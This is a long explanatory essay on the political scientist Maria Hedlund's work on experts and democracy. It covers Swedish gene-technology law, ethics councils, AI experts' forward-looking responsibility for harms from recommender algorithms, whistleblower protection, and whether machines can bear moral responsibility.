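# Maria Hedlund on the responsibility of experts in AI development

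## Who is Maria Hedlund, and what problem does she study?

Maria Hedlund is a Swedish political scientist at Lund University who studies how experts influence political decisions about new technology and how that influence affects democracy. Her early work dealt with gene technology. Since 2017 she has asked who is responsible for steering artificial intelligence (AI), often with the Lund philosopher Erik Persson. In 2022 the two argued that AI experts, as a profession, carry part of that responsibility.

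Hedlund took her PhD at Lund in 2007 and is now an associate professor and senior lecturer there. She also coordinates AI in Society, a master's course in the social sciences. With Persson and the psychologist Lena Lindström, she teaches a free online course on AI ethics, which the Swedish government commissioned for professionals who work with AI, whether or not they are experts in it. *AI*, a set of slides by Hedlund and Persson about the course, lists its topics as algorithmic bias, surveillance, democracy, artificial consciousness, responsibility and control.

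On her staff page at Lund University, Hedlund describes her subject as "the classical dilemma between democracy and expertise". A parliament that wants to regulate gene therapy or machine learning needs advice from people who understand it. But voters did not choose those people and cannot remove them at the next election, and a voter who suspects that an adviser is wrong seldom knows enough to show it. Experts therefore have more say than others over matters that concern everybody. Hedlund accepts that experts have a role in politics, but she worries about which questions they end up settling. Doctors should judge whether a treatment is medically safe, and citizens should decide whether society permits it, but in practice advice about safety easily becomes a decision about permission.

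### Gene technology in Sweden

In her dissertation, *Demokratiska genvägar* ("Democratic shortcuts"), Hedlund (2007) reconstructed how Sweden made its laws on medical gene technology between 1981 and 2006. She used the official documents and 21 interviews with politicians, committee members, ethical advisers and officials.

Hedlund used two tests, based on equality and autonomy, to judge whether the process was democratic. First, people must have a reasonable chance to voice their views and must use it at least occasionally. Second, decision-makers must respond to them by giving reasons for their decisions and for rejecting the alternatives, which Hedlund calls responsivity. She applied both tests separately to people who accepted the official definition of the problem and to people who disputed it. The distinction matters because how a problem is defined strongly influences which solution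 is chosen. Hedlund regards problem definition as the most important stage in political decision-making.

The Swedish process did fairly well at letting participants express their views and much worse at responding to them. Politicians responded to views that accepted the official definition of the problem and mostly ignored the rest. Early on, for example, some participants suggested adoption as an alternative to assisted fertilisation. They got no response, and nobody raised the idea again, because by then involuntary childlessness counted as a medical problem. Nor did anyone in government respond to the view that citizens should help decide how to use gene technology.

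Her most striking case is gene therapy on reproductive cells, which can produce changes that pass to later generations. Legislators banned it twice before it was technically possible. Once medical researchers began to see uses for it, legislators removed the ban from the law and left research ethics committees, where researchers hold a majority, to judge each project. Meanwhile, the meaning of "genetic integrity" changed from protection against having one's genes modified, in the 1980s, to protection of information about one's genes. Hedlund points out that a committee on genetic integrity would have found it harder to propose that such therapy could be allowed under the old meaning of the term.

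Oredsson (2007) reported in the university's press release, *Closed doors when experts make decisions*, that experts hold the discussions behind closed doors. The dissertation's findings are more mixed. When most of the organisations the government consulted objected to its proposal on which women could donate eggs, the government changed its position and cited their arguments. Over many years, many groups also took part in discussions about the handling of genetic information, and they received substantive answers.

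The case against the experts also has two weaknesses. Hedlund heard few voices from outside the political, media and scientific elites, but she could not tell whether this was due to expert influence or was typical of national politics in Sweden. A comparison with a less technical law might have helped. She also inferred "invisible expert influence" when the files showed a sudden, unexplained change of direction that matched what experts wanted. She may well be right, but a private bargain between ministries would leave the same gap in the files.

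Defenders of expert committees can find a good argument in the same material. Unlike most of its European counterparts, Sweden's national council on medical ethics, known as Smer, had politicians as its decision-making members. Participants told Hedlund that the council heard every opinion and that only the arguments counted, whoever made them. They thought this was possible because the meetings were closed. The philosopher Christian Munthe, who studied the guidelines for genetic testing of embryos, found that practitioners who stood to gain from permissive guidelines had influenced them. He concluded that the remedy was for politicians to rely more on independent experts.

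Hedlund accepts much of the praise for Smer. In *Democratic expert influence through bioethical advisory commissions?*, Hedlund (2010) described the council as a working bridge between politicians, civil servants and scientists, with hardly any connection to the public. She argued that more openness would have improved both the quality of the law and its legitimacy. By 2011 she also doubted whether politicians should have seats. Her conference paper that year was titled *Why does inclusion of political representatives in advisory expert committees hamper democracy?*, which presupposes the harm. But the practical proposals in her dissertation were modest. She suggested meetings with citizens and panel debates with an audience, and neither would stop a council from also talking in private. The argument from candour therefore weakens her position less than it first seems to. Whether full openness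 would make such councils worse is an empirical question, and participants' testimony is weak evidence on it.

### Can anyone be an expert on values?

An ethics council is harder to justify than a medical panel, because citizens in a democracy have an equal claim to decide questions of value. Hedlund (2014), in *Ethics expertise in political regulation of biomedicine*, therefore separated ethics expertise from moral expertise. Ethics expertise is skill in analysing moral problems systematically. A trained philosopher can say what follows from a given moral theory, or where two positions differ. Moral expertise would be knowledge of which position is right. Hedlund doubts that anyone can claim it in politics. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, she argues that even if there are moral truths, people disagree about them and so have no agreed way to identify who knows them.

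The problem arises when politicians ask a council for a single agreed recommendation. To agree on one, the members have to rank values against each other. Their expertise does not cover that ranking, but their answer still reaches parliament with the authority of expert advice. The search for consensus thus turns ethics experts into supposed moral experts. Hedlund thinks councils should set out several defensible positions, with the reasons for each, and leave the choice to the public and to politicians whom voters can hold to account.

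The most direct reply comes from discourse ethics, which grounds moral norms in agreement reached through argument. *The Authority of the Clinical Ethicist* applies it to ethicists who mediate in hospitals. If consensus makes a moral norm defensible, then an ethicist who builds consensus is helping to make rules that people have a moral reason to follow, and mediation makes a kind of moral expertise possible after all. This argument works better for a hospital, where the people who must live with the decision can be in the room, than for a national council, whose rules bind millions of people who took no part in the discussion. Discourse ethics itself requires the agreement of everyone affected.

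Poort and Bovenkerk, in *Changing expectations of experts*, defend ethics committees differently. They blame governments and the public, who treat normative expertise as if it were scientific and so expect the wrong things of the committees. This is close to Hedlund's own diagnosis, but it suggests keeping the committees and correcting their mandate. Since Hedlund also wants ethicists to go on advising, the remaining disagreement seems small. It is about whether a government in a hurry would ever accept a list of positions when it could ask for a verdict.

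In 2024 Hedlund widened the argument from councils to a general habit she calls ethicisation, the tendency to frame a problem as ethical, possibly at the expense of its economic, legal or political sides. One of the two risks she sees in this is under-reliance on ethics expertise, which means asking for ethical advice and not heeding it, so that ethics serves as an alibi. Her example is the EU directive on biotechnology patents. The European Commission proposed it in 1988, but it passed only in 1998, after long public resistance to patents on human biological material. In the meantime the Commission had set up a group of ethics advisers, whose approval helped the directive pass. Only one of the group's first six members was a moral philosopher; the others came from law and genetics.

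Over-reliance means taking the existence of ethical advice as a sign that somebody has dealt with the whole issue. Hedlund's example is the many ethics guidelines for AI, of which one inventory listed 173 by April 2020. They cover transparency and fairness at length, but give less space to the low-paid workers who label training data. In one review, 70 of 84 guidelines contained no principle on environmental sustainability. Few address whether a given system should exist at all.

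Hedlund grants the obvious defence that a first set of guidelines cannot cover everything and may open a public debate, but argues that the first framing still shapes the debate for everyone who joins later. Her distinction between under-reliance and over-reliance is weaker. The EU's expert group on AI had 52 members, three of them academic ethicists, and Hedlund treats a shortage of ethicists as a possible sign of both. If the same fact can count as either, it is hard to see what evidence would distinguish them.

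### The move to AI

Hedlund began studying AI through a project at Lund's Pufendorf Institute in which twelve researchers from twelve disciplines discussed extraterrestrial, synthetic and artificial life. In the resulting book, her chapter *Artificiell intelligens* (Hedlund, 2017) compared what policymakers and their advisers in Sweden, the EU and the United States were writing about robots and AI. As in her earlier work, she asked whose voices count and who decides which values should govern the technology.

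Sweden relied on its usual official inquiries and expert bodies, without asking whether they suited the subject. Members of the European Parliament called for a new expert agency and for dialogue, chiefly with companies and developers. The Americans did the most to consult the public. In 2016 President Obama's science and technology council held four open seminars, invited public comments, published them in full and used them in its report. Many of the comments came from people who already worked with AI or studied it, so Hedlund did not treat them as representative of the American public. She also noted that the American planners wanted to build ethical norms into algorithms and admitted that this was difficult, but did not say how a society should decide which norms to include.

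Hedlund then led a research project from July 2019 to June 2023, with Persson as the other researcher and funding from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. According to Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development*, they planned to identify realistic scenarios for who should do what, when and under which circumstances, and to compare the scenarios' likely long-term effects in terms of safety, democracy and the promotion of AI development. They also aimed to start a discussion about which distribution to choose, given how much people value each of the three. In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) asked experts about responsibility only with regard to safety and democracy, not the promotion of AI development.

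### Two senses of responsibility

Suppose a visitor slips on the icy steps of an apartment building and breaks a wrist. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for something that has already happened, so it concerns who should have gritted the steps, whether they knew about the ice, and whether they deserve blame. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to make sure that something happens in the future, such as the steps being safe tomorrow, whether or not one caused the problem. It might fall to the caretaker, who has the grit, or to the neighbour who gets up first. The caretaker need not spread the grit in person, as long as somebody does.

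Hedlund and Persson chose the forward-looking sense of responsibility because their subject is the future of AI, and most of what worries them has not happened yet. Blame is also unusually hard to assign when AI is involved. In their course slides, they discuss an incident in Nevada with a car and a pedestrian robot. The candidates for blame include both machines, their manufacturers, the human in the car, the organisers of the fair and the state's lawmakers. To be morally responsible for what happened, a person must have helped cause it, been able to do otherwise and understood the consequences. Machine learning makes several of these conditions harder to meet, because users control the system less than they control an ordinary tool and manufacturers do not fully determine how it behaves.

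Forward-looking responsibility has a lighter basic requirement, which is that one must be able to influence the outcome. Many people and organizations meet it, including programmers, companies, users and governments, but it does not determine how to divide the work among them. Hedlund and Persson use values such as fairness or equality to decide that, though they also ask fairness for whom and equality of what. They add that the division must be efficient.

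### Why safety and democracy?

An obligation to bring about a good future has to specify what would make the future good. Hedlund and Persson chose safety and democracy, rather than justice, peace or welfare, because values change over time and people living a century from now may care about different things. They argue that the best people today can do is leave their successors able to choose. Someone must survive to make those choices, so Hedlund and Persson define safety as the survival of sentient biological life, human and other. The survivors must also have a real say, so they define democracy as all citizens having the same right, and a genuine chance, to help settle the affairs they share.

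This definition of safety is much narrower than the everyday one. A world full of surveillance and accidents would count as safe, provided that sentient life survived. The definition makes more sense alongside the 2017 chapter, where Hedlund thought it unwise to be certain that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was too far off to plan for. Democracy is the more debatable choice. Future people might not want it, and then the present generation would have imposed a value on them after all. Hedlund and Persson's reasoning suggests an answer, that democracy would let people decide on other values, including how they want to govern themselves. But this is still a value commitment, and someone who ranks welfare above self-government has no strong reason to share it.

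The two goals can also conflict. If the people who build AI are best placed to see a danger coming, safety is a reason to make them responsible for preventing it. But they can hardly take on that responsibility without power over what gets built, and nobody elected them. In the title of an online seminar for Chalmers University of Technology on 11 June 2024, Hedlund asked whether forward-looking expert responsibility for AI is "necessary but democratically undesirable". In her abstract, in Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024), she takes it as obvious that technical experts are responsible for the quality of what they develop, but leaves open how far their responsibility extends to the consequences and what such responsibility would mean for democracy.

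## Are AI experts responsible for harms they did not intend?

In *Expert responsibility in AI development* (2022), Hedlund and Persson argue that AI experts, as a profession, are to some extent responsible for harms they did not intend. They have in mind harms that occur without anyone making a mistake, when a feature works as intended but also damages something its makers were not thinking about.

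They use "AI experts" to mean people with first-hand technical knowledge. These include researchers, such as computer scientists and mathematicians, and the developers, designers, programmers and engineers who build the systems. The definition excludes lawyers and sociologists who study AI and the officials who regulate it. This narrow definition suits the argument, which depends on what technical people in particular know and can do.

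### From capacity to responsibility

Many people have enough influence over AI to bear forward-looking responsibility for it. Hedlund and Persson use two grounds, capacity and position, to decide who should bear more. Capacity is the knowledge or skill to bring about an outcome. Position is being well placed to act, like a passer-by standing next to someone who falls. A programmer at a large platform often has both, as does an engineer on a government advisory committee who helps choose which facts politicians hear before they decide.

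They next draw on the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who argued in 2009 that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of getting things wrong. Suppose officials ask during a pandemic whether face masks reduce infection, and the evidence is incomplete. Either answer a scientist gives could be wrong, and the two errors would do different kinds of damage. How much evidence is enough depends partly on which error would be worse. Douglas thinks scientists must weigh this themselves, because they are best able to.

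Hedlund and Persson extend Douglas's argument to experts who are not scientists. An engineer's knowledge of AI is about as hard for outsiders to acquire as a scientist's knowledge of viruses, so the same reasoning seems to apply. They then extend the argument to technology that works as intended. This is a bigger step, because Douglas was writing about false claims, and a programmer whose system works as intended has not made a false claim.

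Hedlund and Persson use a distinction that Douglas borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knows that an action puts others at unjustified risk and does it anyway. Speeding for fun is reckless, but speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital may be justified. A negligent person does not know about the risk but should have known. Neither fault requires a malfunction. Someone who burns leaves next to a neighbour's washing is negligent even if they made no error about how fire works. Hedlund and Persson conclude that AI experts have a duty to make a reasonable effort to foresee how their work could affect safety and democracy, even where neither the law nor their manager requires it.

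The argument is weakest in its appeal to experts' capacity. Hedlund and Persson say that experts have a larger responsibility within their own field. The scientist in the mask example is weighing uncertainty about a scientific claim, which is part of the job. A programmer who tries to predict how a ranking system will affect public debate is doing political science, and may be no better at it than anyone else. Hedlund and Persson partly answer this by suggesting that experts should also gain a general understanding of the society in which their systems will operate. This is reasonable, but it bases the duty less on what experts already know and more on what they ought to learn.

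### The programmer and the echo chamber

Hedlund and Persson's main example is a recommender algorithm, the software that decides what a social media user sees next. A programmer builds one to keep people on the platform so that the company can sell more advertising. The algorithm learns what each user likes and supplies more of it, so users stay longer. But according to Hedlund and Persson, users then meet fewer views that differ from their own and come to think that everybody agrees with them. They become less tolerant of disagreement, and bad arguments are less likely to be exposed in public debate.

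The programmer is responsible for the direct effect of her code, since she wrote it to hold attention and it does. Her link to the effect on democracy is much less direct. She may be a freelancer who supplied one piece of a system she has never seen whole, to her boss's specification, and that piece may do nothing without the others. It could be unreasonable to expect her or any of her colleagues to foresee what the whole system would do to a country's politics, and probably none of them could change it alone.

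This is the problem of many hands, in which it seems reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome, but no single member meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose account Hedlund and Persson follow, warns that if nobody feels responsible beforehand, nobody prevents the harm.

Holding the group responsible raises another problem, because a group has no mind and cannot care about what it does. Van de Poel's solution is to look for collective aims, which individuals have in their own minds but can achieve only together. Companies, states and universities also have rules for deciding which actions count as the organisation's own. Hedlund and Persson think a profession is easier to hold responsible than most groups, since people choose to join it and accept its duties when they do. A profession may also foresee more than its members can individually.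 Van de Poel defines a group's knowledge as what its members would know if they all shared their knowledge, and by that standard AI experts together know a great deal.

But it is doubtful that AI workers form a profession in the required sense. Doctors and lawyers need a licence and can lose it for breaking a binding code, whereas anybody may write a recommender algorithm. The philosopher James Muyskens, whose work on nurses Hedlund and Persson cite, ties a profession's duties to its exclusive rights, and AI workers have no such rights. Hedlund and Persson themselves call the idea tentative.

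The ethicist Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for a PhD thesis and found them aware of the ethical side of their work but poorly equipped to deal with it. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin describes conferences where developers examine each other's models for technical faults but gain no prestige from raising ethical ones. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives, but she expects developers to account for their choices. On this evidence, AI workers could build the profession that Hedlund and Persson need, but have not yet done so.

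Van de Poel's definition of group knowledge also fits AI badly. Engineers at rival companies often cannot share what they know, because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Even if they could, a thousand programmers might together know little more about public opinion than one does. A single company meets the conditions for collective responsibility better than the profession does, because it has a decision procedure and can see its own data. Hedlund and Persson do not deny that companies are responsible too, but they suspect that companies treat damage to democracy as somebody else's problem and so do not encourage their experts to look for it.

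### Twitter and Facebook

Hedlund and Persson illustrate the theory with two companies. Twitter is their good example, because it investigated whether its algorithm favoured one political side and published the results.

When Twitter introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a 4% sample who had the personalised timeline. The groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million users respectively, according to The Conversation. The researchers calculated how much more likely people with the personalised timeline were to see tweets from a given party's legislators. A score of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means double the reach.

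Between April and August 2020, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany there was no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones. Party membership made no detectable difference to the amplification of individual politicians. Parties can still differ when their individual members don't, because a party's combined reach also depends on how much its members' audiences overlap.

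Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right did better. They measured what people saw, not how it affected them, so the study does not show that the algorithm harmed public debate. For Hedlund and Persson, the important thing is that Twitter looked for a problem and told the public what it found. They count this as taking forward-looking responsibility and call the case "more hopeful" than Facebook's.

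That hope did not last long. Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability team had led the study, according to Scimex's *Twitter algorithms amplify right-wing politics*. The paper on expert responsibility appeared online in June 2022, and that November, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive, Twitter cut the team. VentureBeat reported that everyone on it lost their job, including its head, Rumman Chowdhury. According to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023), the members had expected this and rushed out months of research in the preceding weeks. In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (2023), Chowdhury wrote about the harm that unchecked power in technology can do.

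Other companies made similar cuts. Bove reports that Microsoft closed its ethics and society team and Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, though both said they were moving such work into their product groups.

These events show a problem with the theory. If experts must have influence to be responsible, an owner who fires the people studying a harm also ends much of their responsibility for it. The remaining engineers still have a duty to investigate, but they have less time and access to do so. How much responsibility experts can take therefore depends heavily on their employer.

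Hedlund and Persson use Facebook as their bad example. Frances Haugen, a computer scientist and former product manager there, testified to the US Senate and the European Parliament in autumn 2021 that Facebook's systems amplified division and extremism, and that its leaders knew this and misled the public. She had belonged to the company's civic-integrity group, and when Facebook dissolved it, she decided she could do more from outside. Hedlund and Persson regard her whistleblowing as an expert taking responsibility, and say that the leaders' responsibility is even greater if they hid what they knew. They add that testimony is not proof and that they use hers only as an illustration.

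However, the Facebook example does not quite fit the argument. If Haugen was right, Facebook's leaders were reckless, and criticising people who conceal a known danger requires no new theory. The harder case is the negligent expert who never looked for the danger. Hedlund and Persson also count Facebook's leaders as AI experts, although their power over the algorithm came mainly from running the company.

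### What should the experts do?

Hedlund and Persson conclude that AI experts should investigate how their technology affects society, even when no employer has asked them to, and tell decision-makers and the public what they find. Experts should explain how a system works and warn about possible side effects early enough for people to debate them. They should not decide which values the technology ought to serve. Hedlund and Persson write that being able to make a difference does not give anyone a moral right to choose which difference to make. This restriction is meant to limit the power that comes with responsibility.

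Outsiders may struggle to tell whether experts have done their duty. If an engineer says that nobody could have foreseen a harm, a person without her training can hardly contradict her. Hedlund and Persson admit that the public may have no choice but to trust her, and that this is unsatisfactory. They reply that ignorance does not excuse someone who should have found out. This standard helps outsiders because a court or a journalist with access to company records can check whether anyone ran a test and what happened to the results. Some researchers can now also study a platform's effects without its cooperation, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records or rearranges their feed, but only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

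### How much can a duty cost?

An engineer may annoy her manager if she investigates without permission, and may lose her career if she publishes the results. Hedlund and Persson notice the conflict between earning a living and serving the common good, but set aside the question of how much sacrifice to expect. That is a large gap, because the duty they propose matters most when an employer does not want it fulfilled. In Griffin's bleak account, developers can quit, quietly do a bad job, claim that an unethical request is technically impossible, or blow the whistle, which often ends their career in the industry.

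In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the law had offered him little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. Most of the harms that concern Hedlund and Persson, such as recommender algorithms making public debate worse, are not illegal either.

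Newer laws have changed this less than their supporters hoped. California adopted an AI safety law with whistleblower protections in 2025, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Federal protection was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

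Good legal protection would make speaking out less risky and so fairer to demand. Until then, a sensible reading of "reasonable effort" would require every AI expert to raise concerns internally and refuse to help hide results, but not to give up a career or a fortune. People can admire Kokotajlo and Haugen without thinking that every engineer who stayed silent failed in a duty.

### Do recommender algorithms harm public debate?

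Hedlund and Persson based their account of the harm largely on theory, including a mathematical model of how opinions spread. Since then, several teams have changed what real users see and measured the results. Most studied affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing political side.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the echo-chamber idea. It supported part of the idea, finding that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and only 14.7% from the other side. But when the researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for three months around the 2020 election, in an experiment with 23,377 users, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Most of the replacement content came from sources that leaned neither way,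 so users still did not see a balance of both sides.

Related experiments on Facebook and Instagram had similar results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) covers one that moved users to a chronological feed. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

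These results do not show that the platforms were harmless. Facebook's ordinary feed began to show relatively more trustworthy news in November 2020, partway through the experiments, so the experiments may have used an unusually good version of the algorithm as their baseline. In the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the project's leaders also suggested that a few months might be too short to undo the influence of platforms that people had used for years.

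An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) supports that suggestion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists it had shown them. This would explain why the Facebook experiments found no such effect, although people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users. Neither switch affected polarization.

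Hostile content seems to have a small effect on how users feel about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. When they moved these posts down the feed for a week, users' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale. Showing users more of them cooled those feelings by 2.5 degrees.

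Together, these experiments are evidence against the simple version of Hedlund and Persson's example, in which people become intolerant because they see too much that they agree with. They do not rule out a different harm, in which an algorithm spreads hostility or shifts opinion in one direction. They also do not settle whether algorithms damage debate as a whole, because each experiment changed the feeds of only some users while politicians and newspapers kept writing for the usual algorithm, and none measured how well citizens answer each other's arguments.

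If political scientists with Facebook's own data cannot agree on how the algorithm affects democracy, it is hard to call a programmer negligent for failing to predict its effects. This uncertainty weakens the case for a duty to foresee harm much more than the case for a duty to investigate, because only investigation could have shown which harm to worry about.

Investigation can also remove a company's justification for taking a risk. A risk is reckless only if it is unjustified, and a company might justify its algorithm by saying that a gentler one would drive users away. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five gentler algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Polarization fell slightly, with the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowing by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook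 and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

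## How should responsibility be divided between experts and everyone else?

Companies, governments and ordinary citizens can all influence how AI develops, so experts need not carry the responsibility alone. Some people would also hold machines partly responsible. In January 2017 the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament proposed making robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The European Commission did not take up the idea. Hedlund (2020) argued in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions") that a machine cannot be responsible for its decisions unless it is conscious.

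### Can a machine be responsible?

Machines already make decisions that matter to people. One of Hedlund's examples is the "caseworker robot" in the social services of Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality. The software only applies its program, so it can't consider circumstances that the rules leave out, as a human caseworker can. Engineers would call it autonomous because nobody guides it while it works. Philosophers reserve the word for someone who also chooses their own goals. Hedlund argues that autonomy in the engineers' sense is not enough to make a machine morally responsible.

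The main opposing argument is functionalist, meaning that whether a machine is a moral agent depends on how it behaves and not on what goes on inside it. John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot can be a moral agent without being conscious. It must work independently of its programmers and operators, and behave as though it intends good or harm and has a responsibility to someone else. A care robot that met these conditions would seem to believe that it should look after its patients, and Sullins considers that enough for moral agency. Migle Laukyte compares machines with groups, which people often treat as agents although a group is not a human being. If a machine can act in the physical world and follow social conventions, Laukyte would count it as an artificial person and allow it to be held responsible for harm.

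Hedlund contrasts this with the work of Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They argue that a company's members control what it does, so the moral responsibility is theirs. A robot depends on its makers in much the same way, and values that somebody programmed into it are not its own. Hedlund adds that punishing today's machines has little point because they cannot experience it as punishment. She concludes that a responsible machine would need consciousness as well as everything a responsible person needs, including an understanding of morality.

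This conclusion does not fit easily with Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. A conscious machine would still have makers who chose its values, and Hedlund does not explain why that would stop mattering. Her condition is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious and, as she points out, its sellers may want buyers to think it is. She cites the philosopher Susan Schneider, who recommends assuming that a sophisticated AI may be conscious. That is a sensible reason to treat a machine well, but it would be a dangerous rule for assigning responsibility, since a company could use the doubt to blame its own product.

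In Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, the researcher Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic takes a different view. She denies that one person is always responsible for a car crash or a refused loan, and argues that AI systems must share responsibility. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because several people can share responsibility.

Machines that learn make responsibility harder to share. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that they create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do because nobody could predict or control it. His example is Aibo, a toy robot that can learn new ways of walking. If the robot learns to gallop across a thick carpet to save battery power and then knocks over a small child, it is not obvious that either the manufacturer or the parents should have foreseen the accident.

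Sebastian Köhler and colleagues reply that there is no responsibility gap. Nobody controlled the robot at that moment, but people chose to put it in a situation where they knew it would act by itself, as a dog owner does with a trained dog. They add that someone can be responsible even when it is hard to work out who, or how far. Hedlund describes this as blurred responsibility, in which many people are responsible but their shares are unclear. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also argues that autonomous AI causes no gap.

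The reply works better for forward-looking responsibility than for blame. Parents who did not know the toy could gallop may not deserve blame, but somebody can still have a duty to test the next model on carpets. Hedlund left open who should have such duties and how to divide them.

### Five principles from climate ethics

A year later, in *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) turned to that question. They borrowed five principles from the debate about who should cut emissions and pay for adapting to climate change, and examined what each would mean for AI. They did not try to rank the principles.

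They include individuals, companies and governments in a single scheme for dividing responsibility. They doubt that a company can strictly be responsible for anything, since it has no consciousness, but they find it practical to treat it as if it could. A functionalist might ask why we shouldn't treat machines the same way. The best answer is probably that a company contains people who can understand a duty and act on it.

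Suppose a large AI company sells a city a system that selects benefit claims for fraud checks, and the system wrongly selects immigrants' claims more often than other people's. An engineer at the company helped build the system. One claimant, a recent immigrant, loses two months of payments because of it.

**Effectiveness** means giving responsibility to whoever will achieve the most with it. The company can correct the system for every city that uses it, the engineer can correct her part of it, and the claimant can complain. Most of the responsibility therefore goes to the company. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether excluding individuals altogether would be more effective. They also warn that a division that seems efficient in theory will fail if the people affected by it find it grossly unfair.

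**Ability** gives a similar result, because the company has the most knowledge, money, control and political influence. But Persson and Hedlund suggest that knowledge of ethics, political science or development studies could be just as important as technical knowledge, which implies a wider idea of an expert than the one they used in 2022. The claimant also knows what happens to a family when the payments stop, which the engineer may not.

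**Desert** normally assigns responsibility for what someone has already caused, as when a polluter has to clean up a river. Persson and Hedlund apply it to the future of AI by basing it on creating risks or potential benefits, whether or not any harm or benefit has followed yet. The company and the engineer have created such risks or potential benefits, unlike the claimant, so the engineer would have had a duty to look for bias before the city bought the system.

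**Equality** could mean that all three have the same share of responsibility. Persson and Hedlund think this is impossible while people differ so much in knowledge, power and money, though the shares could become more equal. It could also mean dividing responsibility in the way that makes the risks and benefits of AI more equal. The company would then have the largest share, because it can remove the bias. But Persson and Hedlund expect that including more kinds of people in decisions would also help produce equal outcomes. A group that included immigrants might have asked about such errors before the city signed the contract.

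**Need**, which Persson and Hedlund interpret as vulnerability to the effects of AI, is the least settled of the five. If responsibility follows need, the claimant might have the most responsibility because she has the most at stake, or the least because she already has enough to cope with. The second view is more common in climate ethics, where its supporters would excuse poor countries from some or all of the costs. If the aim is instead to meet the needs of vulnerable people, responsibility should go to whoever can best protect them. Persson and Hedlund adapt Karl Marx's slogan about abilities and needs to say that the most able should guide AI so that it benefits the most vulnerable.

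The principles lead to mostly the same conclusions about the responsibility of the company and the engineer, but to different conclusions about the claimant's. Persson and Hedlund's most distinctive argument concerns people like her.

### Does responsibility bring influence?

Persson and Hedlund claim that whoever is given responsibility must also be given matching influence. They imagine an association whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for its finances but forbids the board to make financial decisions. They consider this both irrational and immoral.

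Persson and Hedlund warn that if the city relieves the claimant of responsibility out of kindness, it will probably reduce her influence as well, and it might even use her lack of responsibility as an excuse for not asking her opinion. They also warn that if experts get more responsibility because they are more able, they will need more influence to fulfil it, although they already have more than most people. This is why Persson and Hedlund hesitate to copy the climate debate, in which a poor country saves money if it does not have to cut its emissions. A poor person who has no part in guiding AI may lose her say in it.

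The claim is convincing in one direction, because it is unfair to make people responsible for something they cannot affect. But people can have influence without responsibility. Patients can refuse an operation without a duty to run the hospital. The claimant could likewise have a right to appeal, or a vote on whether the city buys such systems, without a duty to repair them. Persson and Hedlund warn only that she will probably lose influence. That worry is realistic, but a legal right to be heard would protect her better than an extra duty would.

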